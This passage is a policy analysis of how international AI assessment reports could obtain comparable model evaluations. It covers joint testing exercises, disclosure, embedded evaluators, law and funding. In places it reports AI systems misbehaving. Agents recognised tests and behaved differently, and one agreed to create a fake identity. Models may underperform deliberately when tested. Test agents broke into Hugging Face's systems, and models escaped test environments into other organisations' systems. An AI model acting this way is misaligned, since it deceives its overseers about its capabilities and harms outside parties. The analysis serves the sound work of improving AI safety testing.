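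On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the UK, Singapore and US institutes intentionally prompted the model in different ways to see how the results would change. The UK used basic instructions without examples and scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and scored 77.5. The US had the model reason step by step, put extra work into improving its prompts, and scored 82.7. Debugging couldn't remove these differences, so the institutes reported the whole range. To choose one figure, they would first have to agree whether they wanted the model's performance with ordinary instructions or with the best ones they could write.

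The second exercise had nine participants: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the exercise tested the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran the tests on one platform so that every language used the same harness.

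Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though results for both models stayed within about 10–15% of the English ones. Some of that difference may come from the translations. For example, an English name left in a Telugu prompt makes the question mixed-language, unlike the English version. It is hard to keep tasks the same when people have to rewrite them for each language and culture.

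Seah and colleagues describe the third exercise, which had the same nine participants and tested agents. In one strand, led by Singapore, two models worked through 156 tasks per language involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The larger model behaved safely in 46% of cases on average and the smaller one in 23%. A 23-point gap is far larger than chance would produce with 156 tasks, so small samples can still support some rankings.

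The scoring was less reliable. Human reviewers and two AI judges assessed each run. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The AI judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter than the humans. A tester who relied on them could therefore find a difference between languages that came from the judging rather than from the agent. The human reviewers also disagreed with each other on some tasks, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity.

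In the other strand, led by the UK, three participants ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises and varied the settings one at a time. Most changes had little effect. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, although one model had used up its limit in about 81% of its failed runs on the harder benchmark. Raising the temperature clearly reduced one model's success rate and left the other's unchanged.

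Settings can still matter despite this result. The models solved only about 8–10% of the tasks on the harder benchmark and often got stuck repeating themselves. A larger budget will not help a stuck model, whereas Astra gained a great deal from a better memory. Seah and colleagues warn that low token limits could lead testers to underestimate more capable models. Testers need to measure these effects again for each new generation of models.

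The common test environment had faults of its own. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. In another task, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. The search was crude, and a better model could have found a way around many of the faults. Still, a shared test environment can give every tester the same wrong result, much as the faulty ozone data affected every climate centre that used it. The size of the error may also differ between models.

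The exercises show that testers in different countries can align their methods. They are much less useful as evidence about particular models, because the network was studying methods and the two later reports do not link results to named models. The exercises also relied largely on open models, which any institute can run on its own computers. The United States belongs to the network but is not listed as a participant in either later exercise.

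Test recognition can also undermine a comparison between two models whose protocols match. If one model behaves differently because it has recognised the test and the other has not, their results come from different conditions, which the protocol will not reveal. Some agents in the third exercise remarked that they were in a simulation. One went along with a request to create a fake identity while warning that people should use "such simulations responsibly", so recognising a test can make a model look more dangerous as well as safer. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Testers can search a model's reasoning for such remarks, but the network warns in its guidance that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers are still working on how to measure this unstated recognition. CMIP has never needed to correct for this problem because a climate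 model cannot detect whether it is simulating the past for a comparison or the future for a government.

### What reviewers can inspect

An assessment can cite evidence if its reviewers can inspect what that evidence is based on. The IPCC's rule on sources is a reasonable starting point. It prefers peer-reviewed literature and allows unpublished material only if authors justify using it and reviewers can see it, even if the public cannot.

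METR and ARC Prize publish reports of their own testing as web pages. Under the IPCC's rule, an author could use these reports only by justifying their use and giving reviewers access. Excluding them for lack of peer review would be a loss, because a journal might take a year to publish a result, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. The access requirement is more important. In the GSM8K exercise, Singapore's score of 89.9% looked plausible, and other institutes found the problem only when they read the code and logs.

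The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says testers should keep a record of everything the model received and produced, the reasoning of any AI judge, the exact versions of the model and the evaluation code, the company that hosted the model, and every relevant setting. Testers should also record which prompts and settings they tried and rejected. With this record, a reviewer could adjust a score for differences in the number of attempts, the scoring method and, within limits, the computing budget, without running the model again. This matters because the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

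Some of the record has to stay private even for harmless subjects, so that test questions don't end up in a model's training data. ARC Prize publishes some games and its testing code but keeps a "semi-private" set for its main scores. An outsider can check the method on the public games but has to trust ARC Prize about the rest. Letting an assessment's reviewers see the private set under a promise of confidentiality would satisfy the IPCC's rule without making the questions public.

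### Results that testers and developers withhold

Confidentiality is harder to avoid when evaluations test dangerous capabilities. CMIP can put its output in an open archive because simulated climate data can't be used to hurt anyone. A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a pathogen more infectious can be used as instructions, and a log of a successful cyberattack may describe a flaw that the software's owner hasn't fixed. Under the network's guidance, testers who bypass a model's safeguards should also document their methods and the effects, which is good scientific practice but produces records that would be useful to criminals.

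Developers have commercial reasons for secrecy too. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. In return, OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning, to a version of the model METR calls "railfree" (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and to information about internal incidents. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

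METR was probably right to accept those terms, since refusing would have meant knowing much less about the model. But if developers can stop results they dislike from being published, the published results will look better than the full set, even if every published figure is accurate. An assessment author who sees only the published figures cannot estimate this selection bias.

Jackson and colleagues call for "transparent and tiered disclosure", in which different readers see different amounts of detail. The public might get the score, its uncertainty and a description of the protocol that leaves out anything dangerous. A small group of vetted reviewers could read the full logs in a secure place. This would meet the IPCC's rule, and the reviewers would have caught a fault like the one in Singapore's score.

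Choosing the reviewers is the obvious problem. The UN panel's members come from many countries, and its reviewers presumably would too. A government that regards a model's hacking ability as a military matter won't want foreign reviewers to read the logs, even if they sign confidentiality agreements. If it lets only its own specialists read them, those specialists may well be the people who did the testing.

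An attested summary requires less from governments and developers. An independent body inspects the full records and signs a short statement of what the testers did, which protocol they followed, and what they found. The testers could also publish a digital fingerprint of the logs, so that anyone who later gained access to them could check that they hadn't been altered. Under a strict reading of the IPCC's rule, this would not be enough, because the assessment's reviewers would see only the statement and couldn't inspect the evidence behind it.

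An attestation protects well against a tester who invents or misreports a score, but much less against honest mistakes. In 2024, an inspector who checked only that Singapore had followed its own protocol would have approved the 89.9% result. To catch such mistakes, the signatory would also have to judge the protocol, preferably by rerunning part of the test, and would then need almost as much access and expertise as the tester. It would also need the trust of governments that distrust each other. A statement from the UK AI Security Institute might satisfy only the UK's allies, so two signatures from rival countries would be far more useful than two from friendly ones.

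Graded disclosure is therefore the better option where governments and developers will allow it, and an attested summary is better than a bare claim where they won't. An assessment could use both and state its confidence accordingly, for example by not ranking models from summaries alone. It could at least require every confidential result to come with the eight elements of its protocol and the name of anyone who could have blocked publication.

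None of this deals with tests that a developer suppresses entirely. Preregistration would help, with the tester recording the planned experiments before receiving the model. The network's guidance already treats this as best practice. After their first exercise, its members also discussed agreeing in advance on how to report negative results. A public register need only list the kind of test planned and the model to be tested, which reveals nothing dangerous. If a registered test produces no published result, the assessment's authors will at least know to ask for it.

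## Whether an assessment report could influence developers, testers and governments

A climate modelling centre normally has to run its own model, so IPCC authors get nothing from a centre that stays out. Developers sell access to many leading AI models over the internet, however, and anyone who pays can test them. An AI assessment could therefore change which tests exist by influencing testers and their funders, even if developers ignored it. The fifth premise, that those who control access to the models, the money and the staff would respond, is plausible for these tests. The case is much weaker for tests that need a developer's help. In 2026 two developers agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but they did so after a series of security incidents and on terms that make the companies hard to compare.

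### What outsiders can test without permission

In November 2026, METR published two studies on AI's role in speeding up AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) drew on METR's tests of public models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) relied on information that only Anthropic could supply, including results for its unreleased models.

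An assessment report could encourage much more work on public models. Suppose the UN panel announced that its 2027 report would compare models on a particular test of hacking ability. A university team could buy access to several developers' models, run them under one protocol and give the panel its logs. The team would need a budget and, except for open models, ordinary customer accounts.

Testers need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of its launch in September, it had access for 10 business days and used five tasks. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. A yearly assessment can usually wait until a model is on sale, but it would then miss models that a developer is still using only internally, and including those can change the results.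 Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own index of benchmarks. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

To avoid mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability, testers need a model's safeguards removed, which also requires the developer's consent unless the model is open. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI reported testing each other's public models, and both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. By the time the companies published the results, each had released a newer model that the tests did not cover.

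Other tests require access to a model's internal workings or its unedited reasoning. For example, a tester who suspects that a model has recognised a test and is deliberately underperforming can get only limited evidence from its answers.

This matters most for biological weapons and loss of control, where the two AI assessments have the least evidence. A report that influenced only independent testers would improve the evidence on mathematics and programming much more than on the gravest risks.

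### What developers stand to gain and lose

A developer can gain credibility by letting others check its work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them report their conclusions. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to seek trust. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR did its study, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A ministry or bank choosing between two models might also give more weight to a result in an international report than to one in a developer's own document.

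Developers also have a reason to respond when an outsider publishes a result they think is wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI showed that two settings in ARC Prize's harness had lowered its model's score on ARC-AGI-3. This is good evidence that a prominent score can lead a developer to explain its settings and rerun a test, even without an assessment report. If the UN panel printed a disappointing score, the developer would probably raise similar objections with the panel, and some of them would be right. But developers will look much harder for errors that lower their scores than for errors that raise them, so the panel could end up with inflated scores even if every correction it accepted was valid.

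For developers, the main drawback is exposure to criticism, and few companies like paying engineers to help a critic reach unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic invited METR to review part of its August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks were low, but also says that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

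Secrecy is harder to dismiss as self-interest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its study of the company's progress. In a reply reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is valid, because faster progress elsewhere would add to the risks METR was studying, though withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead. If an assessment's reviewers could not see the redacted evidence, the assessment would have little to cite apart from METR's judgement.

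Developers also have to consider liability. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control. A company lawyer who reads that complaint will see every published test failure as possible evidence in the next lawsuit.

Economists have an argument for why companies might disclose their results anyway. Suppose four developers have taken the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50 and 30. Customers know that all four took it, and they assume that each developer that doesn't publish has the average score of those that don't. If nobody publishes, customers assume everyone scored 60, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing. The other three average 50, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The remaining two average 40, so the developer with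 50 also publishes, and customers can then work out that the last one scored 30.

Some developers will stay silent if publishing has large enough drawbacks. Suppose exposure, secrecy and legal risk together deter developers as much as losing 15 points would. The developer that scored 90 still gains 30 points by publishing, and the one that scored 70 gains 20, so both publish. The developer that scored 50 would gain only 10, so it stays silent, as does the one that scored 30. An assessment that relied on volunteers would then get results from the two safest developers and none from the two that policymakers most need to know about. The assessment could reduce the problem by reducing the drawbacks of taking part, or by making sure readers know who took the test. It could not help much if customers didn't care about safety scores.

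### How developers have treated assessments and earlier promises

The 2026 Safety Report lists 18 companies as industry reviewers, including the five large developers named earlier, which is some evidence of developers' interest. The list does not include xAI or leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Reviewing a draft takes a company a few days of staff time and gives it a chance to object before publication. Taking part shows that these companies consider the report worth reading, but running a common test and accepting the result would require far more of them.

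Developers respond to international events in ways that suit them. Sixteen signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated risk management frameworks in 2025. But each company writes its own framework and chooses what to measure.

Earlier promises about testing had mixed results. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) describes a 2023 pledge by leading developers to share models with the British institute. By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had given access before release. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that the two companies then signed voluntary agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

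The effect of a promise is hard to determine. Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. A year later, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford reviewed their progress for MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) and could not tell whether they would have taken the same steps anyway. Researchers have the same trouble working out what climate centres would do without the IPCC.

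### What came of the pledges to embed evaluators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same.

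Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, signed a voluntary document at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

Anthropic has partly kept its promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic says METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. The company can require redactions in a few categories set out in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

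Not every evaluator at Anthropic has that freedom. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access and places only METR at the top. Organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a business group together, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. That rule seems sensible, because a consultancy with a large contract to protect has an obvious reason to soften its criticism.

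OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the arrangements for METR at Anthropic and for two of OpenAI's assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
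| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Approved staff only, unless OpenAI is told first | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in set categories, but no veto | Redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

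OpenAI's programme does not match Altman's promise. The clearest evidence comes from an organisation that accepted the terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, though the two sides intend to follow up with a fuller assessment in 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but points out that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

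OpenAI defends itself by saying that nobody has settled how such assessments should work. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the company says it expects to deepen these relationships over time and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. But employees may be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

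McCandlish says the work on METR's November study of Anthropic began well before the September pledges and is separate from them.

For an assessment report, the bigger problem is that these projects were not designed to produce comparable results. OpenAI's four assessors are each investigating something different. For example, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind, while Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In 2027 a reader may be able to learn a great deal about both OpenAI and Anthropic and still be unable to say which has the better safeguards.

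METR works inside both companies and could make better comparisons possible by asking both the same questions. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how METR has already brought OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic together in a single study of risks inside AI companies. Transluce will record its working conditions using a standard form from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. If other assessors do the same, readers could at least compare how much each one was able to see.

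The sequence of events suggests that incidents and national politics got the developers to act. Both companies mention the White House document when they explain their programmes. The Hugging Face break-in is a much simpler explanation for what followed than the UN panel's complaint, which appeared the same month, that safety testing depends on developers' goodwill. An assessment might still influence how developers use access they have already granted, for example by giving them and their assessors a common question to answer.

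### Testers, institutes and their funders

Testers should be easier to influence than developers because they want people to use their results. Some of their staff also help to write or run the Safety Report, so they can learn what the report lacks and tell their employers. The same ties could also lead authors to favour tests that their own organisations run.

Whether a citation brings in money is much less certain. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, for work that includes studying autonomous capabilities, conducting risk assessments and investigating incidents. The Safety Report had relied heavily on METR's time horizon in February, at the start of that period. But the Hugging Face incident also happened during those six months, and METR was already well known, so its donors probably did not need the report to learn about it. A citation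 might matter more to a new institute in Nairobi that has to justify its budget to a finance ministry.

It is reasonable to expect assessments to influence testers' plans, but there is little direct evidence of this so far. Showing that citations affect budgets or agendas would require grant applications, budget requests or planning documents that give a forthcoming report as a reason for the work. METR's list of purposes does not settle the question. The evidence from climate science is more direct, because climate centres told CMIP in a survey that the deadline was affecting their choice of model.

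Independent testing needs funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators still lack a viable business model. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. If governments or foundations funded a set of tests for an assessment, testers would have some income that did not depend on the companies they examine. They would also be freer to publish unremarkable results. Repeating the same test each year on new models is useful for an assessment report, but it is not the sort of work that attracts donors or wins academic prizes.

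Experienced testers may be scarcer than money. METR has people inside Anthropic, agreed work at OpenAI, and its own tests of public models to run. An experienced tester who spends four months on one company's private records can't work on a common test of ten companies' public models during that time. Governments struggle to supply more testers. Haven noted in 2024 that leading AI researchers in industry could earn nearly $1 million a year, far more than the American institute could pay. An assessment that asked for many new tests could overload this small group, as CMIP6 overloaded modelling centres.

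Government institutes have agreements with developers, so they could contribute test results that university teams can't. The British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to FedScoop. An assessment would give institutes an occasion to release some of these results more widely and in a common form, though officials who fear losing access may prefer not to upset the developer.

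In a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that the field has few quantitative benchmarks and large gaps in evidence, and that these gaps "must be addressed". His statement doesn't commit any money. There would be much stronger evidence that the report can influence governments if one of them set aside computing time and salaries for particular tests before the next edition.

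### What the law requires

Governments can also compel testing. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires any provider that offers one of the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate it, wherever the provider is based. The Act refers to "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds some detail. Signatories must estimate the most serious risks from a model and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators.

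This duty is stronger than anything an assessment report could impose, but it leaves much of the method open. Jackson and colleagues note that the code calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining them, and that experts disagree about which methods qualify. Two companies could therefore use different tasks, harnesses and scoring rules and both comply in full.

Much of the output is also private. Signatories send a detailed report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may be able to compare the companies, but someone writing the Safety Report probably can't do so from the public summaries.

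Illinois's SB 315 instead provides for audits from 2028. An audit can be valuable without producing a comparable number. If an auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan, a company with a modest plan may pass while a company with a demanding one fails. The public would learn which company followed its plan, but not which model was more dangerous. Audits would help an assessment only if auditors published test results as well as verdicts and used matching protocols.

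Public procurement is a third option. A government could refuse to buy a model unless the developer supplied results under a named protocol. Civil servants could write that into a contract without a new law, and the results would be comparable if every bidder used the same protocol. But a department buying software for tax officials will mostly want to know whether it handles tax correctly, and has less reason to pay for a test of whether the model would help a terrorist. A developer could also decide the contract wasn't worth the trouble.

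### Safe harbours for disclosure

Two groups need protection if more results are to reach the public. The first is outside testers. A tester who tries to get a model to write malicious code may be breaking the developer's terms of use, and the developer could close the tester's account or threaten to sue. A safe harbour is a promise by the developer not to do either if the tester follows certain rules.

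Signatories to the EU code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for their assessments or for publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not, for example, deliberately misuse confidential user data or endanger public safety. Signatories can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This limit would suit an annual assessment quite well, because a team could finish its tests two or three months before the cut-off and still publish in time.

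*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for outside assessors also include a delay before publication so that it can fix problems. This is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but makes less sense for a low score on a published benchmark, which harms only the developer.

Developers, the second group, may keep quiet when a test shows their model helping with a cyberattack, because a regulator or claimant could use the result against them. A legislature could specify that publishing a test result promptly and in full would not by itself count as evidence of wrongdoing. This would reduce the disadvantage of publishing in the earlier example with four developers. If that disadvantage fell from 15 points to 8, the developer with 50 would publish too.

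The protection should cover the disclosure, not the conduct it reveals. If a company's agent broke into a hospital's computers during a test, publishing an honest account should not free the company from paying for the damage. Nor should a developer be able to publish a frightening result, do nothing about it, and claim immunity when someone gets hurt. A safe harbour that applied only to tests under an agreed protocol would limit such abuse and give developers a reason to use the same protocol.

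An assessment body can't grant any of this protection. Developers can promise not to take legal action against testers, but only legislators or courts can change how the law treats a developer's own results.

### Whether law would make a report redundant

Someone who wants better evidence on AI might reasonably push for stronger laws instead of reports. A law binds developers that would never volunteer, and a regulator can punish a company that hides a bad result. In 2024 Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that without comprehensive federal legislation, the best the United States could do was demand that companies keep their voluntary commitments. Experience with embedded evaluators since then supports her view, because each company has decided for itself what its promise meant.

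This objection is right if the aim is to make a reluctant developer test its model. A developer that ignores regulators' requests is unlikely to run tests just because a UN report might discuss it.

Laws alone may still produce results that nobody can compare. The EU and Illinois, for example, could each obtain sound evidence but have different purposes and accept different methods. An international report draws on evidence from all these places, so its writers have a reason that no single regulator has to want matching protocols. They can also update their requests faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI is moving far faster than political institutions. He has a stake in this because he runs a company that such laws would regulate, but a test written into law in 2026 could well be too easy for the models of 2028.

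An assessment report can complement laws that compel companies to test by giving companies in several countries a reason to test in the same way. For example, if successive assessments relied on a particular protocol and explained why, a regulator could cite them when deciding what counts as "the state of the art", a phrase the EU code leaves open. A developer would then have a legal reason to use the protocol, although the assessments had no legal power.

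Other bodies could develop evaluation protocols instead. The network of government institutes and NIST already write guidance on testing, and standards organisations exist to do this kind of work. They can specify a protocol in far more detail than a general report could. An assessment adds a prominent place for the results and a date by which people want them. That could help a good protocol spread, but it is a smaller contribution than developing one.

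Such influence would also give companies more reason to lobby over the report. A company that now sees an unflattering test as bad publicity would have to consider that regulators might soon expect the same test of every model it sells. It would then have good reason to argue for an easier test when it reviewed a draft.

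## Ways for an assessment report to request evaluations

The 2026 Safety Report came close to requesting new research. According to Bengio's foreword, it drew on new scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and new forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future. This work didn't include testing models, but it is the nearest precedent for an assessment that requests evaluations.

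### The scenarios and forecasts in the 2026 Safety Report

The OECD's expert group on AI futures had the Safety Report on its agenda in November 2024, before the first full edition came out, according to a meeting summary (OECD, 2025). *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, later described four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios are based on published research, interviews and extrapolated trends, with information up to October 2025. The Safety Report includes a condensed version.

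Bengio and colleagues write that the OECD collaborated with them to integrate the scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues thank five members of the Safety Report's team for discussions and input, but mention no contract or fee. The two organisations seem to have coordinated related projects. The OECD paper came out on 3 February 2026, two months after the Safety Report's cut-off, so the report's writers must have worked from a draft.

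The two documents are not independent. Hobbs and colleagues name nine outside experts who made substantial contributions, including Bengio and six senior advisers to the Safety Report. Their scenarios are also very cautious. They assign no probabilities and conclude that the evidence cannot rule out anything from a plateau to systems that broadly surpass people.

In the institute's more specific forecasts, experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Five months after the Safety Report published them, the UN panel reported a top FrontierMath score of 88%. The panel may have used a different selection of the problems, so the comparison is rough, but the forecasts seem to have gone out of date before another edition could replace them.

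The institute had its own funding for this kind of work. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* announces a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a three-year survey of experts, skilled forecasters and the public. After the survey launched, a blogger called titotal pointed out an error in how the institute had framed one question, and the institute revised its report. Outsiders had no such chance to correct the OECD paper before the Safety Report relied on it.

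An assessment can get new work from others who already have funding and an interest in the subject. Evaluations would be harder to arrange, because testers also need access to models and a common protocol.

### Four designs

The table compares four ways to request evaluations. The costs are rough estimates rather than published budgets, and assume each staff member costs $200,000 a year.

| Design | Likely participants | Cost | Main weakness |
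|---|---|---|---|
| A list of evidence gaps with a cut-off date | Testers already working on the subject | About $100,000 per edition, with testers paying for the tests | Nobody has to respond |
| A small fixed set of tests for every frontier model | AI safety institutes, METR, Epoch AI, universities | $1.3 million to $6 million a year | Developers can train models towards the tests |
| Evaluations commissioned for the report | A few specialist groups | $1 million or more per study | The report's writers judge evidence produced at their request |
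| A standing public dataset, copied on a set date | Any tester willing to share records | About $1 million a year | It contains only what people choose to submit |

The list is the easiest option to start, because the Safety Report already describes evidence gaps and the writers would have to turn each one into a request. One gap is how much human oversight AI will need when it automates AI research. The writers might ask what share of research tasks of a given length each model on sale by 1 September finishes, and how often a person has to step in. They would name the records they wanted, publish the request with a cut-off date, and read the records they received. Two people could do the extra work in three months.

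Some of the responses would have appeared anyway. METR might well have published its November 2026 studies of AI research even if the Safety Report had not mentioned the subject. Different teams could also answer the same request with incompatible tests. But publishing a list of requests requires no one's permission, so there is little reason not to try it.

A fixed set of tests would be closer to CMIP's compulsory core and its Assessment Fast Track. An organising group would choose perhaps four tests, write one protocol for each, and have testers run the tests on every qualifying model. The group would keep most of the tests from one edition to the next so that readers could follow trends.

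The group would also have to define "every frontier model". Laws and treaty proposals often set a threshold for training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed treaty thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and the EU AI Act uses 10²⁵. A compute threshold would need frequent revision, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. For an assessment, it would be simpler to take each developer's best model on sale and drop any that scored far behind the leader the year before.

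Suppose that leaves 12 models. With four tests of 200 tasks each and five attempts per task, testers would run 48,000 attempts. These would cost $144,000 at $3 each, or $4.8 million at $100 each, a plausible price for agents that work for hours. Six staff would add $1.2 million. The group would therefore save more money by choosing short tasks than by leaving out a few models, but short tasks provide less evidence about what agents can do unsupervised.

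Commissioning suits questions that testers won't answer unless asked, such as how much a model helps a novice with dangerous biology. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology is much easier than helping someone build a weapon. An uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people do a task, would be more convincing. One that paid 200 participants $2,000 each and employed four staff for a year would cost $1.2 million before laboratory expenses.

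The report's writers would define the question and publish a brief. A funder would choose and pay the testers, under a contract that guaranteed publication whatever they found. The funder has to be separate from the writers because the General Assembly asked the UN panel to synthesise existing research. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) likewise says the Safety Report's successor should synthesise research and not conduct new studies.

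With a standing dataset, testers would submit results and protocols in a common format throughout the year. Staff would check and publish each submission. On the cut-off date, they would save a numbered copy, and the report's writers would use only that copy. Anyone could then redo the analysis with the same data, even if the dataset were later corrected. A staff of five could probably run the dataset, but it would need funding indefinitely, and funders tend to prefer projects with an end date.

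Much of the best information would be missing from a public dataset because companies and governments would withhold it. For company data, Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect it and filter, combine or anonymise it before release. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the other institutes, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. If testers mostly submitted results they were proud of, the dataset would give a flattering picture however carefully its staff checked each entry. A fixed set of tests would reduce this problem, because an empty cell would show that somebody had not run a test or had not shared the result.

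### A twelve-month schedule

Suppose the Safety Report's organisers had planned an edition with a fixed set of tests for mid-February 2027. The table works backwards from publication.

| Dates | Step | Basis for the time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February 2027 | Publication | The 2026 edition also came out in February |
| December to mid-February | Reviewers comment and writers revise | The 2026 edition left about two months after its cut-off |
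| 30 November 2026 | Cut-off date | |
| November | Testers analyse results and compare logs | Some faults show up only in the logs |
| September and October | Testers run the tests | Time for reruns when something breaks |
| June to August | Testers and developers agree on access | Nearly three months passed between OpenAI's pledge to embed evaluators and the planned start of Transluce's work |
| Mid-February to May 2026 | Testers try out the tests and fix the protocol | Writers and developers both need to comment |

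Outside testers could skip most of the access stage unless a test needed the developer's help.

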